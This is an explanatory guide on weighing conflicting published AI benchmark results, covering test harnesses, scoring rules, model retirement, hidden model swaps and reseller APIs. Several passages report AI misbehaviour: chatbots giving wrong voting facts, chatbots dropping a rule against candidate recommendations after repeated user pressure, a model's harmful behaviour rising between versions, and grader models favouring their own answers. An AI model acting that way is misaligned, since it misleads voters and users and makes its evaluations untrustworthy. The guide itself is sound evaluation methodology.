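# How to judge conflicting published findings about AI capabilities when the tests cannot be rerun

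## What a capability finding is and why its test often cannot be rerun

A capability finding is a published statement about how well a named AI system does a kind of task, together with the test it is based on. Developers publish findings when they release a model, and universities, testing firms and government institutes publish others. Buyers, regulators and researchers rely on these findings, mostly without having seen the tests, and the findings sometimes conflict.

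Suppose one team reports that a model answered 86% of a set of medical questions correctly, and a second team reports 71% for the same model on the same questions. A reader who can run neither test can conclude from these numbers alone only that something differed between the tests, possibly just luck. Both teams may have accurately recorded what happened under different conditions, so the gap does not show that either made a mistake. Nor can the reader assume that the true figure is near the midpoint of 78.5%, because averaging the scores makes sense only if both teams measured the same thing and their errors were due to chance.

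Conflicts of this size are easy to find where more than one party has tested a model. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported results, so no conflict could appear. In 181 cases, several organisations had scored the same model by the same measure, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. The threshold makes no allowance for chance, so some of the 94 differences may be noise, but chance can hardly explain others. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. "Llama 3.2", a name that covers models of several sizes, scored 20.9% in one source and 61.8% in another on the same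 general-knowledge test.

### From model to score

A single percentage score results from a long series of choices. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many AI benchmarks, traces these choices for GPQA Diamond. This benchmark has 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each.

A careful tester names the snapshot of the model they tested, meaning one dated, unchanging version. Testers usually don't have their own copy of the model, so they send each question over the internet to a company that runs it. That company may be the developer or, if the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), a hosting firm. The choice of company can affect the results. Epoch AI found that some hosts returned empty answers or cut answers off before the agreed length.

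The harness is the software around the model that sets its tools, its memory between requests and the way answers are collected. On GPQA Diamond, the harness does little more than add an instruction to each question and fix a few settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Even so, the four public implementations that Epoch AI compared all use differently worded instructions, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When the model must act over many steps, for instance to repair a program, the harness also determines which tools the model has and when it must stop.

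Testers do not always use every question in a benchmark. OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, because it had trouble running the rest. The model's answers must then be marked against the answer key. On GPQA Diamond, a short program searches the text for the chosen letter, and if the model states its choice in a form the program does not expect, a right answer counts as wrong. Coding benchmarks run the model's code through automatic tests, and some other benchmarks use a second language model to mark the answers.

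The last step is to compute the average, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. Here too, the tester has to decide whether to repeat a request that fails for technical reasons until it works or count it as an error. Epoch AI repeats failed requests until they work for nearly all the results it publishes, but when it compared hosts, it counted a request as an error after three failed retries. Counting failed requests as errors would give the same model a lower score.

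If the invented medical test had 200 questions, 86% is 172 correct answers and 71% is 142. The difference of 30 could have arisen at any point on this path. Perhaps the second team tested an older snapshot, or its host cut long answers short, or its marking program missed answers written out in words. The score would be 71% in each case. With item-level results, which record how the model did on each question, readers could often tell these cases apart, but most never see them.

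### Rerun, replication and reanalysis

Scientists usually try to resolve a disputed result by doing the work again, but this can mean several things, and fields use different terms for them. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data and code, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that each collect their own data. Repeating a test of an AI model can involve elements of both, because the questions and code may stay the same while the model writes new answers each time.

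It therefore helps to distinguish reruns, replications and reanalyses. A rerun is another complete pass through the same test, on what is meant to be the same model. A replication is a new study of the same claim, with questions or methods that may differ from the original's. A reanalysis is a new analysis of the original study's data.

A rerun, a replication and a reanalysis each check something different about the 86% and the 71%. If a third team reruns the second team's test and also gets 71%, the number is stable under those conditions, but it could still be wrong, because a faulty answer key would produce the same agreement. A replication with fresh medical questions tests the underlying claim more broadly, but if the score is 60%, the new questions may simply have been harder. A reanalysis can uncover wrong marking or bad arithmetic without access to the model, but it cannot show what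 the model would have answered on another day.

Some tests can be rerun but not reanalysed, and others can be reanalysed but not rerun. If a model is still on sale but the original team kept only the overall score, the test can be rerun, but the original results cannot be reanalysed. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) reports the opposite case. Sarkar had ranked eight models by how consistently they described the structure of a given prompt when asked repeatedly. Ten weeks later the provider no longer offered four of the eight, so nobody could repeat the study as specified. But Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and could still compare them with the correct descriptions. About one in five of the elements that a model had marked as copied from the prompt matched no marked element there. Reanalysing the stored measurements also showed that the ranking depended on an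 unrecorded choice. When a model had been given the same prompt in more than one round of testing, Sarkar had to decide which round counted, and two equally defensible rules gave different figures for four of the eight models.

### What stands in the way of a rerun

Providers can withdraw models within months of a test. Sarkar tested models through a commercial service between 30 May and 11 June 2026. When Sarkar queried the service again on 17 August, ten of the fifteen models named in the study were gone, including some that Sarkar had tried out but not ranked. One provider's catalogue over one summer is not enough to estimate how often models are withdrawn in general. These models were open, so a team with enough hardware could still run at least some of them, but not through the service that produced the published scores.

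*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) gives a wider count, with 8,931 mentions of named language models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the developer had retired the model before the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it. The count leaves out papers whose abstracts used only the name "ChatGPT" or "Claude", and those studies would be even harder to repeat.

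A model can also become unavailable soon after launch. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index in June but listed it as unavailable at the time. Researchers also stop using models they could still access. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked the use of 62 models in the scientific literature and found that the period of active use shrank by 23% with each later release year. This finding reflects researchers' interest rather than their access, but few teams will pay to retest a model that their colleagues have stopped using.

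A model that is still available may no longer be the one tested, because providers can change the model behind a product name without announcing it. Sarkar could not even prove which weights had produced the original responses.

Outsiders cannot rerun some tests because testers keep the questions secret to prevent contamination. Once a benchmark's questions circulate on the web, they can enter a model's training data, and the model may then recall answers it could not have worked out. Developers also withhold other evidence for safety or commercial reasons.

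Unpublished settings are the most common obstacle, and the best measured. Reuel and colleagues checked whether each result in their collection included the minimum information needed for a rerun. For MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, that minimum is two entries, the temperature and the maximum length of the answer. Of 5,079 reported results, 4,975 (98%) lacked at least one of them. Even the remaining 104 may not be repeatable in practice, because the minimum leaves out such things as the random seed and the hardware. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the entries and the developers none. The collection is a growing community archive, not a census, and Reuel and colleagues expect results outside it to differ from those inside, but the difference would have to be very large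 for the overall share with missing settings to be low.

As a result, a reader can see that two findings conflict but have no way to explain why. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two reports that differed by about ten points on SWE-bench Verified for nominally the same model. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's public code and still could not decide which to cite. The two teams had used different harnesses, and the version label on the official one had changed in the meantime. The audit then scored twelve benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on what they disclose. The eight that test models on multi-step tasks averaged 0.38, while the four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. A single auditor did the scoring in one pass, so the exact averages are less reliable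 than the gap between them.

Even when a test can be rerun, the reason for conflicting results may remain unclear. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over sixteen runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often do not report their prompt and temperature.

The last barrier to rerunning a test is cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at single tasks, spread over nine models and nine benchmarks. That averages less than two dollars an attempt, but some cases are much more expensive. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one run of a leading model through GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant, can cost $2,829. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs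 twice as much* reports a cost of $9,940 to run that model once through the whole Intelligence Index. A team that wants to measure how much a score varies by chance must pay for several runs. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), such costs have made independent testing unaffordable for many academic groups and moved it to private firms, which publish only part of what they find.

Teams that cannot or will not rerun a test often copy its score. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, chosen at random from 64. Eight of them reran the models they compared themselves with under one common setup, and 22 took some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. Language models classified the reports and no human has checked the results, so the counts may be slightly off. If three reports print 86% but two of them copied it from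 the third, a reader should count them as one test when weighing them against a conflicting score of 71%.

People may still be able to check a test that they cannot rerun. Sarkar rechecked seven claims and assumptions of the original study without any new measurements of the ranked models, and only one remained strongly supported. A reader comparing two conflicting findings first asks whether they concern the same model and the same claim, then whether the test conditions matched, whether the questions and the answer key were sound, and whether chance alone could explain the gap. The reader then asks who ran each test and what they may have left unpublished, which parts of the result outsiders can still verify from the published record, and how far the reports together should change a prior opinion of the model.

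## Whether the reports concern the same model and the same claim

Headlines and abstracts shorten a capability finding to a few words, and the shortened versions of two findings can contradict each other even when the full findings do not. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, contrasts "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%", which describes one system at one time, with "Large language models achieve 68%", which describes a whole class of systems that keeps changing. A reader with two conflicting reports should therefore first write out each claim in full and compare each detail.

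### Writing out the full claim

A full claim has six fields: the snapshot, the access route, the settings, the kind of task, the scoring rule and the date. The access route is how the questions reached the model. Testers can use the developer's programming interface (API), which lets software send requests directly, or another company's API, or the public website. The settings include whether the model reasoned at length before answering, whether it could search the web, and what standing instructions it had. Iacono proposes a longer list for authors that includes the region and the model that marked the answers, but few published reports give enough detail to fill it in.

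For the invented medical dispute between 86% and 71%, the comparison might look like this:

| Field | Report of 86% | Report of 71% |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Dated version from March | Product name only |
| Access route | Developer's API | Public website |
| Settings | Long reasoning, no web search | Not stated |
| Kind of task | 200 medical questions | The same 200 questions |
| Scoring rule | Majority vote of five answers | One answer |
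| Date of test | April | September |

The two tests have only their questions in common. The product name may have referred to a newer model by September, and the first team took the majority vote of five answers to each question. The reports can both be true, one of the March version under a majority vote and the other of whatever model the website served in September. These differences show that the teams measured different things, but they don't prove what caused the gap. The 71% is the better guide for someone who wants to know how often a single answer from the website is right.

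When a report leaves out a detail, it is better to ask what that detail would have to be for both reports to be true, and how likely that is, than to assume that it matched or differed. Assuming a match can make the reports seem to contradict each other when they may not, while assuming a difference lets readers explain away any result they dislike. An unstated reasoning setting could easily explain a fifteen-point gap between the reports on hard mathematics, but is unlikely to explain one on questions that the model can answer from memory.

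### How the scoring rule changes the number

Testers who let a model try each question several times must decide what counts as success. Suppose the model has a probability p of answering correctly on one try and makes k tries. Suppose also that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next. With p = 0.8 and k = 5, four common rules give these scores:

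| Scoring rule | The model succeeds if | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-try accuracy | its one answer is right | p | 80% |
| Any of k tries | at least one answer is right | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | 99.97% |
| All k tries | every answer is right | pᵏ | 33% |
| Majority vote | more than half the answers are right | sum of the chances of 3, 4 and 5 right answers | 94% |

A model that fails each of five independent tries with probability 0.2 fails all five with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, so it succeeds at least once in 99.97% of cases. Papers often write success in any of k tries as "pass@k" and success in all of them as "pass^k", so a reader can easily mistake one for the other. A majority vote could explain nearly all of the invented medical dispute, because a model with a 71% chance of answering each question correctly would score 85% by taking the majority vote of five tries.

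These calculations assume that every question is equally hard for the model. If the model instead always answers the same 80% of questions correctly and always fails the rest, all four rules give 80%. Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. If a report gives only a single-try score of 80%, the score for five right answers out of five could be from 33% to 80%, and only item-level results would narrow that range.

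Some benchmarks come close to the second extreme. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes putting 2,336 science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 four times each. The model was right about 93% of the time on the first attempt, and it was either always right or always wrong on roughly 97% of the questions. It must therefore have answered about 90% of all the questions correctly all four times, whereas the formula p⁴ predicts 75%.

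The choice of scoring rule matters more on questions where models are unreliable. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. This test could therefore support both a report that leading models get 97% of easy questions right and a report that they are unreliable on one in seven families of easy questions.

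The 86% comes from a benchmark that concentrates on known weaknesses, so it does not measure reliability on easy tasks in general. The team started each family from a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. The kind of task also matters, since 73% of the wrong answers concerned visual perception. A report on text questions alone could give a much higher figure for the same models without contradicting this one.

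The better rule depends on how the system will be used. Success in any of k tries is informative when something can pick out the right answer afterwards, as a proof checker does in mathematics. If a system will repeat the same task every day unattended, success in all k tries is closer to what its owner needs to know.

### Whether the same model answered

Two reports can name the same model but describe different versions of it. Sometimes a developer has several versions under one name, as Meta did with Llama 4. A provider can also change which version a name refers to. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name in the API. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

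A changed score is weak evidence of a changed model, because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Kaplan recalls that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they asked the same version the same questions again, the answers disagreed 2.8% of the time for one model and 7.0% for the other, so only changes beyond that level point to an update.

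Users often suspect that a model has been changed without notice, and NinjaHawk tested Opus 5.5 for this. From the 2,336 questions, it kept 78 that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, since a small change in the model would show up there first. It then asked these questions every day through a fixed version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The model scored 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. Both changes from the first period were smaller than their standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 1.8 points. An unannounced update is therefore unlikely to explain a conflict between two reports on Opus 5.5 from those weeks, at least for tests run through Claude Code.

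A provider can also route some requests to a different model. Iacono cites Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4.8 could answer requests that set off Claude Fable 5's safeguards. A test with many questions near a sensitive subject would measure a mixture of the two models. If Fable 5 answered four-fifths of the questions and got 90% of them right, and Opus 4.8 answered the rest and got 60% right, the published score would be 84%. A second team whose questions didn't set off the safeguards would measure Fable 5 alone.

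Many companies host what should be the same open-weight model. A host may save money by quantizing the model, storing its weights with less numerical precision. It may also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks the text as machine-made, or apply settings such as the temperature incorrectly. Any of these alters the responses, and the host may not tell its customers.

Readers can best tell whether two reports concern the same model when both give a dated identifier for the snapshot and name the host. Of 40 recent publications that Iacono audited, only seven gave an identifier precise enough to fix the version. The others used names such as "ChatGPT" or "Copilot", which leave the model behind the product uncertain.

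### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same model

People who can still query a model do not have to rely on its name. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out a statistical test that compares responses from two interfaces. It needs no access to the inside of either system, and it works as follows:

1. The tester chooses a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each.
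2. The tester collects about ten responses to each prompt from a trusted reference, such as the published weights on the tester's own computer, and about ten from the interface in question, with the same settings for both.
3. A program compares every pair of responses to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token, a word or piece of a word.
4. The program adds the average similarity within the reference set to the average similarity within the other set, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. The result, D, estimates a distance that statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy.
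5. To find out how large D can get by luck, the program shuffles all the responses together, splits them at random into two new sets and computes D again, many times over. If the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the interfaces differ.

Suppose two reference responses agree at 12 positions on average, and so do two responses from the interface. If a response from one set also agrees with a response from the other at 12 positions, D is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, as expected from a single model. If responses from different sets agree at only 9 positions, D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6, and the shuffling shows whether a value of 6 is unusual.

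In simulations with ten responses per prompt, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. It was much worse at detecting the mildest reduction in precision. It detected a swap for an entirely different model almost every time, but detected a switch between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 in only 75% of trials.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven served something measurably different from the weights Meta had published. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, chance could explain one or two of these results, but is very unlikely to explain eleven. Some services differed more from Meta's weights than a different model would have. Each check cost less than a dollar, so a team that tests an open model through a host has little reason to skip it.

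Different responses can still get the same score. For example, a watermark can change the wording of an answer without making it wrong. A tester who cares only about accuracy can check whether each response is right instead of counting matching positions, but this test misses changes that do not affect accuracy.

For closed models, outsiders have no weights to use as a reference, but they can use responses saved at an earlier date or the developer's official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the official API as its reference to examine "shadow APIs", resellers that claim to offer well-known models. It applied Gao and colleagues' test to eight model configurations from three resellers, alongside a second method that identifies a model from characteristic responses. At one reseller, the responses sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official ones on mathematics and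 science questions. Researchers who bought access there might report a low score for GPT-5 without having tested it. The paper also warns that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

Kaplan's method first compares two samples from one unchanged model to measure how much difference noise alone produces. When the method later finds no change, the result includes how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan tried the method on an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, after training the model further on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked unaffected even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan measured behaviour such as compliance with harmful requests, not capability, but the result suggests that testers should compare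 interfaces under the same settings that the disputed reports used.

A reader can seldom apply any of these methods to two past reports, because they require saved responses to the same prompts from both teams. The reader can still check whether either team verified its access route, and trust that team's model name more if it did.

### The dispute over chatbots' voting answers

A dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026 concerned how testers had accessed the AI products. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) had commissioned a firm, Dewey Digital, to put voters' common questions to seven AI products. IFPG's founder, Gardner (2026), reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample contained wrong or outdated facts. On voting questions,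 Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had found Claude's API and web responses comparable in a separate internal check. McQue (2026) reported both positions for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

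The two sides disagreed about whether the test's error rate also applied to the website that most voters would use, but neither disputed what Claude had answered in the test. Anthropic's objection is plausible because the website does differ from the route tested. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, reports that Anthropic had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve responses to requests for voting advice. But Anthropic said only that safeguards may have been missing, and it gave no error rate for the website. IFPG did make the relevant comparison, but "comparable" means little without the number of questions and the error rate on each route.

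The one-in-three figure is therefore good evidence about Claude through the API in October and weaker evidence about the website. IFPG's check makes it more likely than not that the website had a serious error rate too, but the exact rate may have been different. The ranking of the products would also be unfair if the testers had reached some through an API and others through their public websites.

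The date may also matter. On 17 October, EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reported that Claude was due to start answering questions about polling places and identification later that month. Answers from the beginning and end of October could therefore have come from a product with different features. Error rates also vary with the kind of task, even within IFPG's own study. Across all questions, including those about candidates and their policies, only 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. Headlines quoting 5.1% and 13.9% would seem to conflict, although both figures come from the same report.

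Anthropic's later account of the election, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), states that the company's safeguards pointed people to reliable sources. This does not contradict a high error rate, because a chatbot can name the right official website and still give the wrong registration deadline.

NPR also ran its own test, and the result depends on how it is scored. It asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York races, and all five declined at first. After two or three prompts, which often mentioned that the user was in a hurry, all but Google's Gemini produced lists of candidates to consider. All five followed a rule against recommendations if only the first request is scored, but only Gemini did if a chatbot must refuse every time. OpenAI objected that the experiment did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT, but that objection concerns how often such conversations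 occur and does not dispute what NPR observed.

When the fact-checking organisation Full Fact tested how chatbots handle misinformation, OpenAI complained that tests through an API did not reflect the normal ChatGPT experience. Google said that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and that the same false claims "were consistently debunked" when the company retried them on the Gemini website. Google's retest changed the model version, the access route and the date all at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Google also ran it after Full Fact had contacted the company. Full Fact could not tell which versions people were using in the apps. Both findings may be correct, but readers have only Google's statement as evidence of how the current Gemini website responds.

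### Date and scope

An old result can be true of the model tested but false of today's models. People usually misapply such a result by stating it more broadly than the test allows. To measure how common this is, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched a database of scholarly works for papers from January 2022 to April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates and included 18,574 that evaluated language models. In an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts they audited, the conclusions were about "AI" as a category instead of the models tested.

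The tested models were often well behind the best ones available. Gringras and Salahshoor placed them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median paper's models were 10.45 points below the best public model at the time of the test. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Some of the gap comes from testing a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family was already available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o.

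The size of this lag is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave a test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many of the others. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model listed on the index, the median lag was 3.52 points, about a third of the main figure. Researchers who report dates may also choose models more carefully, so the true figure for the whole literature could lie between the two. Settings are just as hard to recover, since only 21.2% of the full papers on models that can reason at length disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

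Gringras and Salahshoor's audit shows how a conflict can arise from wording alone. Suppose one paper tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning and concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", while another finds that a leading model of 2026 diagnoses well. The two claims are compatible once each is stated in full, with the model and settings tested. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests and do not say that the results of the papers they audited are wrong.

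A recent paper may have tested an old model, so a reader should check the model's release date rather than rely on the paper's date. Iacono's audit covered 40 publications that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. At publication, the median age of the newest model tested was 281 days overall, 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review. Yet three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 tested no model less than 455 days old. In 35 of the 40 publications, the developer of at least one tested model had already released a successor, and only three clearly repeated any of their tests on one. Iacono picked the publications for variety, so these figures cannot be generalized to the whole field.

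How well an old result applies to current models depends on the claim. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they ran the same setup on all the models, fitted a trend to the size of the effect, and compared the trend's value at the end of September 2026 with the original effect. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. By this measure, 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted, and 6% had grown stronger.

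One expired finding concerns invented references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, which rarely made up references, though some still did. A 2023 report of frequent fabrication and a 2026 report of almost none can both be accurate, because they tested different models. "Expired" describes the trend across the panel of models, so the effect can still be strong in a particular one.

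Most of the expired findings were failures that newer models no longer show, such as miscounting letters or overlooking facts in the middle of a long text. The findings that persisted or grew stronger were mostly about preferences and judgement. For instance, models that grade other models' work still favour their own answers, and more strongly than before. Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, so the 44% may not hold for the whole literature. The pattern is still a useful guide, and it fits Iacono's proposal that claims about accuracy and rankings need rechecking after a major release, while findings about people, such as how much students trust a chatbot, may last longer.

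The same caution applies to tests of AI systems as researchers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a benchmark of 97 complete scientific workflows, of which the best systems finished 20. It argues that a test run once shows only how the models of that time performed, and that someone must repeat it on later models to show progress. The repeated tests its authors found showed large gains.

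An old failure is weak evidence against a recent success. An old success usually remains relevant, because one success refutes the claim that AI "cannot" do something, and later models rarely lose an ability altogether. If an older model did well and a newer one from the same developer did badly on the same questions, age is an unlikely explanation, and the first thing to check is whether the test conditions differed.

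## How test conditions change the score

Two teams can ask the same model snapshot the same questions and get very different scores, because the model responds only to what each team's test harness sends it. The harness matters most in tasks with many steps. A set of puzzle games is the clearest recent example.

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation introduced the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game presents a grid of coloured cells without instructions, and the player must find out by trial what the controls do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions the model needs on each level with a human baseline. A model scores 100% only if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline, so it can finish every game and still score less.

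### What a harness changes

Memory has a large effect in these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company investigated a score of only 7.8% for its model GPT-5.6 Sol. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before replying. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the message history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

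OpenAI changed two settings. One kept Sol's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it wrote about a sixth as much text. The model and the games stayed the same, so the settings are by far the most likely cause. But OpenAI gives no score with only one of them switched on, so readers cannot tell how much each contributed.

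Tools can raise the score further. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes a harness called Schema, which has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what happens on the grid, and use it to plan moves. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. Some of the gain may come from second attempts, because the team reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the higher score. Sol therefore has three scores on the same set of games, 13.3%, 38.3% and 95.35%, each accurate for its own test conditions.

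A harness also limits how long a model can work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for Sol's successor, includes a test in which models try to turn known browser flaws into working attacks. Sol scored 5.5% with a 300-turn limit and 11.5% in a test at similar settings where it ran into fewer limits.

The wording of the prompt can also affect the score. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message asking it to avoid needless test files and complexity and to follow the conventions of the existing code. Astra scored 64.5% on the extended version and 53.3% on the main one, just behind the 64.9% and 53.5% that OpenAI lists for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's post does not give Astra's score without the message. Even a one-point effect from the message could have changed the gap between the two models or their order.

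Finally, as on GPQA Diamond, a model can lose points by replying in a form the harness doesn't recognise. ARC Prize accepts either free text that names an available action or a structured reply containing exactly one action. The harness in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* instead lets the model write a list of actions to a file, and sends a reminder if the model hasn't written it. Collecting answers by forced choice, as in the medical triage dispute discussed later, can also change what a test measures.

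### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses. Both tests used the semi-private games, which the foundation does not publish but must send to the developers' systems during testing. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for managing memory, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs for each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons:

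| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 points |
| Xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 points |

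ARC Prize's summary compares the best score from each harness, 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at high effort, so the two scores differ in both harness and effort. At the same effort, changing the harness changed the score by 35.9 points at maximum effort and by 61.5 points with effort set to none.

Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. It means that no single share of the gap belongs to the harness. Moving from no reasoning with the standard harness to maximum reasoning with the adapter raises the score by 63.4 points, from 35.2% to 98.6%. There are two ways to divide that rise:

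- If the effort changes first, it adds 27.5 points and the harness then adds 35.9, or 57% of the total.
- If the harness changes first, it adds 61.5 points, or 97% of the total, and the effort then adds only 1.9.

Both calculations are correct, and the data give no reason to prefer one order over the other. Part of the interaction comes from the scale, because a model already at 96.7% has little room to improve. Memory may also replace some reasoning, since a model that remembers how a game works does not need to deduce it again at every move. That would also help explain why the adapter cost less at every level of effort.

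The smaller differences in the table are less certain because ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run for each score. Chance could explain the variation between 98.0% and 99.9%, and perhaps some of the odd drop to 17.5% at low effort. It is very unlikely to explain gaps of 36 to 80 points that all go in the same direction.

Astra needed the two memory features to get close to 100%, but the same features had raised GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, only to 38.3% on the public games. The results therefore do not support the suggestion in TNW's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, that the harness alone produced the high score.

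### Comparing scores from different harnesses

The launch post put Astra's 99.9% in the same row as Sol's 7.8%, although Astra was tested with the adapter and Sol with the standard harness. Two changed settings in Astra's harness were mentioned in a footnote, but many readers saw the scores without the footnote. TNW admitted that it had repeated the comparison without mentioning the harness.

The comparison is not a valid measure of progress from Sol to Astra because it combines the effect of the harness with the effect of the model. With the standard harness and maximum effort for both, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%. That improvement of 54.9 points is still large, but the mismatched comparison makes it look like 92.1 points. A fair comparison with the adapter would require Sol's score with the adapter on the semi-private games. Sol's result on the public games suggests that this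 score would be well above 7.8%.

An earlier comparison had favored Sol because the test conditions differed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol's score came from OpenAI's harness on the public games, while Opus 5's was the official result, which ARC Prize produces with the standard harness on the semi-private games. Correcting for the different games is difficult because ARC Prize considers the public games harder, yet with the standard harness Sol scored 13.3% on them and only 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

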